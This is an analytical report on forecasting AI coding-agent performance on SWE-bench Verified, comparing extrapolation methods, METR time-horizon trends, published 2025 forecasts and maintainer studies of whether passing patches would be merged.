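As of 31 December 2024, the only measured correction for Verified came from the results of Aleithan and colleagues. They found that 25 of 112 passing patches were wrong, so the forecaster multiplies each score by 87/112, or about 0.78. This lowers the six scores in the series, from March to December 2024, to roughly 17%, 20%, 30%, 38%, 41% and 43%.

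The last figure is imprecise because it rests on only 112 patches. The true share of wrong ones could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%, which puts the corrected baseline between 38% and 47%. Using one factor for every agent is also a guess, because all the checked patches came from SWE-agent with GPT-4. A better model might write fewer patches that pass by luck. If so, the later scores need a smaller correction, and the real rise was steeper.

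The forecaster makes no deduction for solutions in the issue text, because the forecast includes issues that suggest a fix. Deducting those solutions as well would lower the baseline to about 25%. The forecaster also adds nothing for unfair tests, because OpenAI had just spent considerable effort removing them and nobody had measured how many were left. Contamination was a known risk of unknown size, so it should extend the forecast's range downward without changing the central estimate.

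A forecaster who multiplies the score by the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge must start from the raw 55.0%. That share already accounts for wrong patches, because maintainers reject them along with badly written ones, so starting from the corrected 43% would subtract them twice.

### What the later studies change

The table applies each correction separately to the 55.0% baseline. The correction for unfair tests divides the score by the share of tasks that are sound, which assumes that the agent passed none of the unsound ones.

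| Source | Published | Error corrected | 55.0% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | October 2024 | Wrong patches pass | 43% |
| Wang and colleagues | March 2025 | Wrong patches pass | 49% |
| *UTBoost* | June 2025 | Wrong patches pass | 53.6% |
| Brand and Denain | June 2025 | Correct patches fail | 58% to 61% |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Correct patches fail | 66% |

The 2024 correction for wrong patches now looks too large, though it could still be right. It would give OpenHands a score of 41%. Wang and colleagues measured 49.2% after running every test, or 38.6% if every patch that behaved differently from the human fix is counted as wrong.

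The errors also partly cancel. Correcting for both the 11% of wrong passes and Brand and Denain's estimate of unfair tasks gives a score of 52% to 54%, almost the same as the raw score. Using OpenAI's estimate of unfair tasks gives about 59%. That is probably too high, because tasks with unfair tests also tend to be hard, so an agent would fail some of them even with fair tests.

Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. If the agents of December 2024 had depended on familiar code as much as the models that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested in 2026, their scores would have been 6 to 14 points too high, and a baseline of 53% would fall to between 39% and 47%. That is nearly the range the forecaster reached in 2024 by correcting for wrong patches alone. The agreement is partly luck, because newer models have had more chances to see the benchmark and its answers, so the effect was probably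 smaller in 2024. Some of the advantage from familiar code would also carry over to new issues in the same projects.

Contamination could also distort the trend more than the baseline. A fixed share of faulty tests affects all agents similarly, but if each new model has memorized more of the answers than the last, raw scores rise faster than ability.

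## Extrapolating the scores, and how the forecasts turned out

To predict what share of patches maintainers would merge at the end of 2025, the forecaster first needs a pass rate for that date. The best public agent scored 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024. The forecaster extrapolates raw scores like this one, without correcting them for wrong patches. Fitting a straight line or a logistic curve takes only scores and dates. Two more elaborate methods were published in early 2025, slightly too late for the forecaster, though much of the data they used already existed.

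### A straight line

A line assumes that the score rises by the same number of points every month:

S(t) = S₀ + r·t

Here S₀ is the latest score, r is the monthly gain and t is the number of months ahead. When OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2%. The rise from that score to 55.0% in December was about 5.5 points a month. At that rate, the score would pass 100% in about eight months and reach 120% by December 2025.

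A line through the six scores in the series, from 22.4% in March 2024 to 55.0% in December, is less steep than one based on less data, but it still rises 3.9 points a month and passes 100%, an impossible score, in November 2025.

Trend lines can work for forecasts a month or two ahead while a score is far from its limits. Over a year, the forecaster has to cap the line somewhere, and that choice determines the forecast.

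### A logistic curve with a chosen ceiling

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling L:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^−(a + b·t))

The constants a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The curve assumes that the ratio of S to L − S grows by the same factor in every period. With a ceiling of 100%, this is the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, so the forecaster can do the calculation by hand:

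1. In August 2024 the ratio was 33.2 to 66.8, or 0.50. In December it was 55 to 45, or 1.22. It had grown by a factor of 2.46 in four months.
2. The following year contains three more four-month periods, so the ratio grows by 2.46³, or about 14.9, and reaches 18.2.
3. A ratio of 18.2 solved tasks to each unsolved one is a score of 95%.

With a ceiling of 90%, the forecaster divides the score by the distance left to 90. That ratio rises from 33.2/56.8 to 55/35, a factor of 2.69. If it grows by the same factor in each of the next three periods, the score reaches 87%.

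The six scores are not enough to determine which ceiling is right. Two curves fitted to all six, one with each ceiling, never differ by more than half a point during 2024 but are almost seven points apart by December 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this problem as a reason not to fit logistic curves to its own data, because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

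The forecaster therefore has to choose the ceiling from other evidence, such as the share of tasks with unfair tests. In December 2024, 90% was only a plausible guess. OpenAI's audit later implied a ceiling of about 84%, which the table includes for comparison. The last row uses the 71.7% score that OpenAI had announced for its unreleased model o3.

| Scores used | Line | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 90% | Ceiling 84% |
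|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.2% in August, 55.0% in December | 120% | 95% | 87% | 82% |
| All six, March to December | 103% | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| 33.2% in August, o3's 71.7% in December | 187% | 99.7% | 90% | 84% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The curve with the 84% ceiling came closest to this, but its ceiling was too low, because a model scored 93.9% the following April.

When o3 is the last point, each logistic forecast is almost exactly its ceiling, because the curve is so steep that it flattens out well before the end of the year. The calculation then adds nothing to the forecaster's guess about how many tasks are solvable. The forecast also depends on the starting point. Amazon's agent also has an August 2024 score, 38.8%, and starting from that instead of GPT-4o's 33.2% lowers the first row's forecast from 95% to 90%.

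### From date to ability to score

A direct fit relies on a handful of record scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, brought in more data by splitting the forecast into two steps. They first predicted a model's general ability from its release date, and then predicted the benchmark score from the ability:

ability = c·date + d

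score = σ(m·ability + n), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

They fitted the first step only to models that were the best of their time, and the second to all the models they had. They measured ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess and rise when a player beats strong opponents. The same method can start from the amount of computation used in training, but companies had stopped publishing that figure for most leading models.

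Substituting the first formula into the second gives σ(m·c·date + m·d + n), so the forecast is still a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The second step lets the forecaster estimate the curve's steepness from many models, including weak ones, instead of from a few record scores.

Pimpale and colleagues tested this on 38 older models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the next one. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the leading models. Adding Elo as an intermediate step reduced the error to 9.5 points, and using an index of the models' other benchmark scores instead reduced it to 8.2. When they started from computation rather than date, however, adding the Elo step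 raised the error from 11.9 points to 19.7.

Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, and none involved agents, so they are weak evidence of how well the method forecasts Verified scores a year ahead. The method also assumes that whatever makes people prefer a model's answers in a chat makes it better at repairing software. Pimpale and colleagues recognised that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, might not fit that pattern and might improve faster than forecast.

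The researchers made two forecasts for January 2026. The lower one, 54%, was for models in a simple scaffold they had built, with a limit of 50 messages. The higher one, 87%, also used the best scores on public leaderboards. The gap was already large in the data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in CodeStory's system.

### The time horizon and its doubling time

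All three methods predict a score that cannot exceed 100%, so they become less useful as scores approach that limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which instead tracks task length, which has no maximum.

They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and each model attempted every task about eight times. For each model the researchers then fitted

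P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Models' horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

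The horizons grew exponentially with release date:

h(T) = h₀·2^(T/D)

Here D is the *doubling time*. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year. If the best model now has a one-hour horizon, and so succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, then by the formula the best model a year later will succeed on about 74% of them.

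Small changes in the doubling time have large effects over several years. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, about 6.5 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Those doublings would take 3.7 years at 207 days each, but about 2.5 years at 143 days, the doubling time Kwa and colleagues found using only models from 2024.

The result also depends on where the human completion times come from. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to Verified, using the estimates developers had made when screening the tasks, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, which means horizons grow 37-fold in a year. They suspected this was too fast, because the developers had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. That makes weak models' horizons look too short and the later growth too steep.

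People who know a project work much faster on it than people who don't. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, o3's 110-minute horizon corresponds to 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's work. The running forecast's one-hour limit is for an engineer who knows the code, so it would be far too optimistic to assume that a model with a one-hour METR horizon can solve half of the issues that take such an engineer an hour.

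A model's 50% time horizon can mislead because the model may not have an even chance of success on each task of that length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A model's failures therefore often depend on the kind of task rather than on chance, so a second attempt may not help.

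### A pass rate for the running forecast

On 31 December 2024, a forecaster could extrapolate the scores with a straight line or a logistic curve. The line gives impossible scores. The curve fitted to all six scores gives 85% with a ceiling of 90%, and 91% with a ceiling of 100%. Fitted only to the August and December scores, it gives 87% and 95% with the same ceilings. The running forecast therefore uses a central pass rate of 87%.

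The lower end of the range, about 75%, comes from halving the steepness of the six-score curve from December on, with a ceiling of 90%, to allow for slower progress. The upper end, 95%, allows for fast progress and few unfair tests. This 80% range is wide for a score that starts at 55%, but there were only six scores to fit, from several different scaffolds. o3's score suggests a result in the upper part of the range, but some of the 2024 gains may have come from memorised fixes, which would suggest a lower one.

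### What happened in 2025

The best scores rose quickly in the first half of 2025 and slowly in the second. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reported a record of 62% in December 2024 and 70% by the following spring. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, reached 74.5% in August, and the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The running forecast of 87% was six points too high, though the result was within its range.

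Several groups had published forecasts. The table shows how they did, with the most recent deadlines last.

| Forecast | When people made it | What it predicted | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | March to December 2024 | Best score of 2024 on the full SWE-bench | 30.9% | 29.38% |
| Metaculus | From August 2024 | Date of 75% on Verified | 2 August 2025 | 12 June 2025 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Best Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
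| AI 2025 survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | Best Verified score by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | Best Verified score by the end of 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, higher case | Early 2025 | Best Verified score in January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |

The forecast with the smallest error in the table is also the least informative. It comes from *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The question opened in March 2024, the month of Devin's 13.86% score, but the median forecast of 30.9% dates from its close on 31 December, when there was almost nothing left to predict. The result still fell just below the middle half of the forecasts, which ran from 29.4% to 34.8%. Some forecasters may have been counting Genie's 30.1%, which the official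 leaderboard had left out.

Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) is the only case in the table where progress was faster than forecast, by about seven weeks. Only 11 people took part, and their combined forecast gave a 25% chance that models would reach 75% before 19 March 2025, so some of them had probably not updated in months. The resolution date is also hard to reconcile with the 74.5% that the AI Futures Project gives as the best score of mid-2025. Metaculus and the AI Futures Project probably followed different rules about which systems count.

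Ten people answered a third Metaculus question in February 2025, and their forecasts were the least accurate of all. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 90.5% to 96.9%, which made little allowance for unfair tests or for problems that would remain hard to solve.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the scenario, the score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, and the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow.

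Pimpale and colleagues' higher forecast held up better than their lower one. The higher forecast was six points too high for January 2026, less than the 9.5-point typical error in their own tests. They also predicted that the best agent would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% in April 2026, so their timing was almost exactly right. The lower forecast, for simple scaffolds, was too low. It predicted 54% for January 2026, but the 100-line scaffold mini-SWE-agent scored 65% in July 2025. That scaffold is not identical to the one behind the forecast, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models came to need much less help from their scaffolds than the 2024 data implied.

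All of these forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no progress, which would have missed by 26 points, but they were no more accurate than the hand calculation. The logistic curve through six scores, with a 90% ceiling, missed by about four points, less than any of the published forecasts for the end of the year.

### Why so many forecasts were too high

Epoch AI doubts that impossible tasks explain the 80.9% score. That score would be close to perfect if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, but the estimated error rate is 5% to 10%. In Epoch AI's own runs of many models, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. The later score of 93.9% also suggests that fewer than a fifth of the tasks are impossible.

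Whether progress slowed in 2025 also depends on the ceiling chosen for the curve, so the scores alone are not enough to establish that agents improved more slowly that year. With a ceiling of 100%, progress in 2025 was about 60% as fast as in 2024. With a ceiling of 90%, it was just under 80% as fast, and with a ceiling of 84%, it was slightly faster than in 2024.

A stronger explanation is that some forecasters started too high. AI Digest, which ran the survey, did not count o3's 71.7% because, it says, that score came from the best of five attempts. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, and some respondents reasoned upward from 72%. *AI 2027* also started from 72%. The best score that AI Digest would accept was still only 70% in the spring, so anyone who took 72% as the public record for December was adding the progress of early 2025 to a starting point that already included it.

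This cannot be the whole explanation, because other respondents started from 55% and the median was still too high. Respondents also pointed out that companies were tuning their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. It suggests that models may still fail on some problems, or that the forecast may have missed by chance.

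There are also two reasons in the 2024 record. Better scaffolds had supplied some of that year's gains, and by December this source of improvement was running out. The second reason is that extrapolating with a logistic curve assumes the remaining tasks are a smooth continuation of the ones already solved. The tasks still unsolved at a score of 75% included many of those with vague issues, unusual requirements or large fixes, and an agent that makes most repairs easily can still fail on these for months.

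Five of the six forecasts in the table were too high, but this is weaker evidence of general over-optimism than it seems, because four of the five concern the same benchmark in the same year and would all have been too high or too low together. The survey's other benchmark forecasts were not too high. Respondents expected 62% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 60% on OSWorld, which tests using a computer's desktop, and the results were 82% and 72.6%. They were almost exactly right about a benchmark of machine learning research and another of very hard mathematics.

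Forecasts based on the time horizon trend were too low. In METR's revised data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, has a horizon of 320 minutes. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have reached only about 150 minutes by then. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, at 170 to 729 minutes, but it excludes 150. Agents were therefore improving faster than their long-run trend on longer tasks during the same months that they fell short of forecasts on Verified. This would be expected if Verified was running out of tasks that could distinguish good agents from each other.

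Forecasters who expected an even bigger acceleration were wrong too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

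### Why good score forecasts did not predict real-world measures

The survey's respondents were much less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based on the companies' latest monthly figures, to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

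Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains only a few billion of the gap, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than these respondents expected.

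Epoch AI suggests that real-world forecasts were worse partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate. That is surely right, but the errors also went in different directions. In the same year, the respondents overestimated Verified scores and public concern but underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* overestimated Verified scores and how much AI would speed up AI companies' own software research, but slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Scaling the real-world predictions by the error in the scores would therefore not have fixed them.

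Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR's tasks have complete instructions, and a program can check the results. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources, a changing environment or a lack of clear feedback, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. If that holds for software repairs in general, a benchmark could overstate agents' ability and still give a fair idea of how quickly they are improving.

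Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate both the length of real tasks that models can complete (their time horizon) and how fast it grows. Using data that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026, Naam calculates that their models completed 80% of real internal tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The extrapolations gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

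Some of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to the code, while the companies' tasks belong to people who know their projects well. If such people are 5 to 18 times as fast, as METR's maintainers were, a gap of 33 to 41 times shrinks to roughly 2 to 8 times, which is still substantial. The slower growth is harder to explain, but the data cover only a few months at one company, and people may give an agent harder or vaguer tasks as it improves.

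The running forecast has the same problem. Its pass rate turned out to be six points too high, which would be a small error in the final answer if maintainers accepted most passing patches. But no benchmark score in December 2024 contained information about what maintainers would accept, and traders in the two Manifold markets on AI coders couldn't infer it from scores either. The forecaster has to estimate the acceptance rate separately, and an error in that estimate could easily be larger than six points.

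### Has progress sped up?

A forecaster extrapolating after 2024 needs to know whether the old pace still applies. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for models released since 2024 fell to 89.

The revision shows how much these figures depend on the tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The horizons for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, even though none of the models had changed. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR relied on estimates for the others.

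*METR Time Horizons* (2026) took the revised figures to mean that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold. It attributed the faster pace to companies rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of the companies' computing budgets.

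Progress showed no visible slowdown at the start of 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes one researcher's January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The forecast already allowed for progress faster than the long-run trend, but it soon looked too conservative. In February, five weeks after it was made, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least sometimes, which left too few hard tasks to measure it precisely. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Measuring a time horizon still requires tasks that models fail, so the metric can hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks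 do, although it was meant to avoid this problem.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) gives the underlying measurement. An index that combines many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not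 the cause.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public record is less clear. The blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see an unchanged pace apart from one jump in the spring of 2026. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with competitors, and cites two economists who find that higher spending explains much of the faster pace.

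According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling is a return to normal. Even so, METR's whole range is above 1, and the horizon data point the same way, so progress on checkable tasks has probably sped up since 2024. A forecast that carried the average pace since 2019 into 2026 would have been too low.

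Models have done less well on tasks where no program can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements for public models with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker where the work called for judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A program can check whether a software change passes hidden tests, but a maintainer's review involves a good deal of judgement, so merge rates could rise more slowly than pass rates even while the benchmark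 trend accelerates.

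## From passing tests to being merged

The forecaster expects the best public agent at the end of 2025 to pass the hidden tests on 87% of tasks. The running forecast asks what share of the agent's first patches a maintainer would merge unedited. One formula connects the two:

merge rate = p·a + (1 − p)·f

Here p is the pass rate, a is the *acceptance rate* (the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge), and f is the share of failing patches that they would merge.

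The last term is small. Maintainers occasionally want to merge a patch that fails the tests, but in a later check by METR this happened on only one issue in 27. At that rate, with 87% of patches passing, the failing ones add about half a percentage point to the merge rate.

The acceptance rate matters far more. With the same 87% pass rate, the merge rate is about 78% if the acceptance rate is 90%, and about 26% if it is 30%.

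### A guess in place of a measurement

By December 2024, hardly anyone had measured how often maintainers accept patches that pass the tests. The closest figure came from Aleithan and colleagues, who judged 78% of an agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified to be correct. That is roughly an upper limit on the acceptance rate, because maintainers will not merge a patch they notice is wrong.

The rest of the evidence was anecdotal, such as the helper function SWE-agent duplicated and the small errors James Grugett found in MentatBot's changes. Measurements remained rare long afterwards. When Cognition, the company behind Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) described it as the first to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch.

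A forecaster could start from the 78% and assume that maintainers would ask for changes to a third of the correct patches, which gives an acceptance rate of 52%, or about 50%. Only a handful of examples support the "third", so the forecaster should allow for anything from 25% to 75%.

The running forecast is now 0.87 × 0.50, plus the half percentage point for failing patches, or 44%. Combining the uncertainty in both rates gives an 80% range of about 20% to 65%. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty in the acceptance rate. If the forecaster had known that rate to be exactly 50%, the range would have been only about 38% to 48%.

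### Eighteen tasks from working projects

In August 2025 METR published a small study of the gap between patches that pass tests and patches that could be merged. It used 18 issues from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

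Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests that the human authors had written. It passed those tests in 38% (±19 points) of its runs. METR's researchers then picked one run per task at random and judged whether the project could merge the patch without substantial extra work. They excluded runs where the agent had found the human fix on GitHub.

Reviewers examined 15 patches and considered none of them mergeable, including the four that had passed all the tests. None of those four included adequate tests. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other faults in code quality. One did not implement the core function correctly.

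Apart from errors in core function, these faults were about as common in the 11 patches that failed the tests as in those that passed. So in this small sample, passing the tests was no sign that the agent had also dealt with documentation or style.

One stdlib task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which can consist of several codes. The human author called an existing function to count the visible characters. The agent wrote a new function that finds every boundary between characters, and counted those. It also added three input type checks that the human version lacks.

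METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average, and at least 15, to make each passing patch mergeable. The average is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing each patch with the human one, without asking the projects' maintainers.

Four passing patches are too few to determine an acceptance rate. If maintainers would merge half of all passing patches, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. If they would merge a quarter, it would happen almost one time in three. The result should have moved a forecaster from 50% towards the lower end of the range, but not to zero, partly because METR chose large, mature projects with very high standards and partly because it spent little effort adapting the agent to them.

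### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In its March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR replaced its own researchers with four active maintainers, who could merge code. It recruited them by cold email, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python code. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and models pass about the same share of those 95 as of the full set.

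The tasks were also much smaller than in the August study. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August. This makes the March study a much better match for the running forecast, which is about small issues.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models on the benchmark. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state before the fix, and the maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would any pull request. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

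They reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

METR sorted the rejections of passing patches into poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of core function, though some rejections had no recorded reason. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often, but its acceptance rate hardly rose because maintainers rejected the additional patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

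| Model | Patches that passed, of 95 | Pass rate | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | 32% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63% | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66% | 50 min | 8 min |

The last two columns apply METR's time horizon method twice, once with a test pass as success and once with a maintainer's approval. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon shrinks from 50 minutes to 8. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones, because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length, and it trusts only the finding that tests give much longer horizons. (One of its charts gives the average difference as 27.5 hours. The five pairs of horizons differ by about 27 minutes on average,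 so the unit is evidently a slip.)

An acceptance rate measured on one model may not apply to another. GPT-5, for example, passed only two fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, and its time horizon based on maintainers' decisions was a quarter as long.

### The human patches that maintainers turned down

The maintainers also reviewed a random half of the original human patches, 47 in all, without knowing that their projects had already merged them. They accepted 68%.

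Maintainers turned down a third of the code already in their own projects, but they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and gave about 85% of the human patches a rating of 80% or more. They mostly agreed that the work was nearly finished and differed over the last details. Cognition found something similar when it built its benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from real changes. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had merged. Audits often found rare cases that the merged code had missed.

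METR treats the missing 32% as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This assumes that maintainers would reject an equally good patch from a model just as often, which is reasonable but unproven.

The 68% is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out. The figure doesn't measure how often people succeed at the first attempt, since the human patches were final versions that the projects had accepted.

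### From 56% passing to 21% merged

METR reports the average gap between passing and merging, and the average merge rate follows from it in three steps:

1. The five models made 5 × 95 = 475 attempts, of which 265 passed. The average pass rate is 55.8%.
2. Before any adjustment, the merge rate was on average 34.9 points lower than the pass rate, which leaves 20.9%.
3. Dividing by 0.68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 30.7%.

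Maintainers therefore actually accepted about 37% of the passing patches (20.9/55.8), which the adjustment raises to 55%. METR's headline, that maintainers would not merge roughly half of passing patches, is based on the adjusted figure.

These steps imply an adjusted gap of 25.1 points, while METR reports 24.2. Most of the difference is probably because METR left out about 2% of the patches, which its notes say were corrupted. Removing about ten of the 475 attempts raises the pass rate to about 57%, the merge rate to 22% and the adjusted rate to 32%, which narrows the gap to 24.5 points.

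The calculation also assumes that maintainers would merge none of the patches that fail the tests (f = 0). METR checked this with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. If maintainers would merge one in 27 failing patches (3.7%), the average merge rate rises by 1.6 points. But METR had not chosen the 31 patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would add 8 points. OpenAI's audit found overly narrow tests in many of the hardest tasks, which is a reason to suspect that the true rate is above 3.7%.

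Many of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. On average, maintainers would merge 21% of all attempts, but about 32% both passed the tests and were, in the maintainers' view, at least 80% of the way to mergeable. A forecasting question that allowed small edits would have had a noticeably higher answer.

The adjusted gap between passing and merging also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest's patches, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

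### Whether merge rates rise more slowly than scores

Multiplying future scores by a fixed acceptance rate assumes that the rate stays constant. METR reports that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, and calls this weak evidence. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and the standard error includes only uncertainty from the sampling of tasks, not from the choice of the five models.

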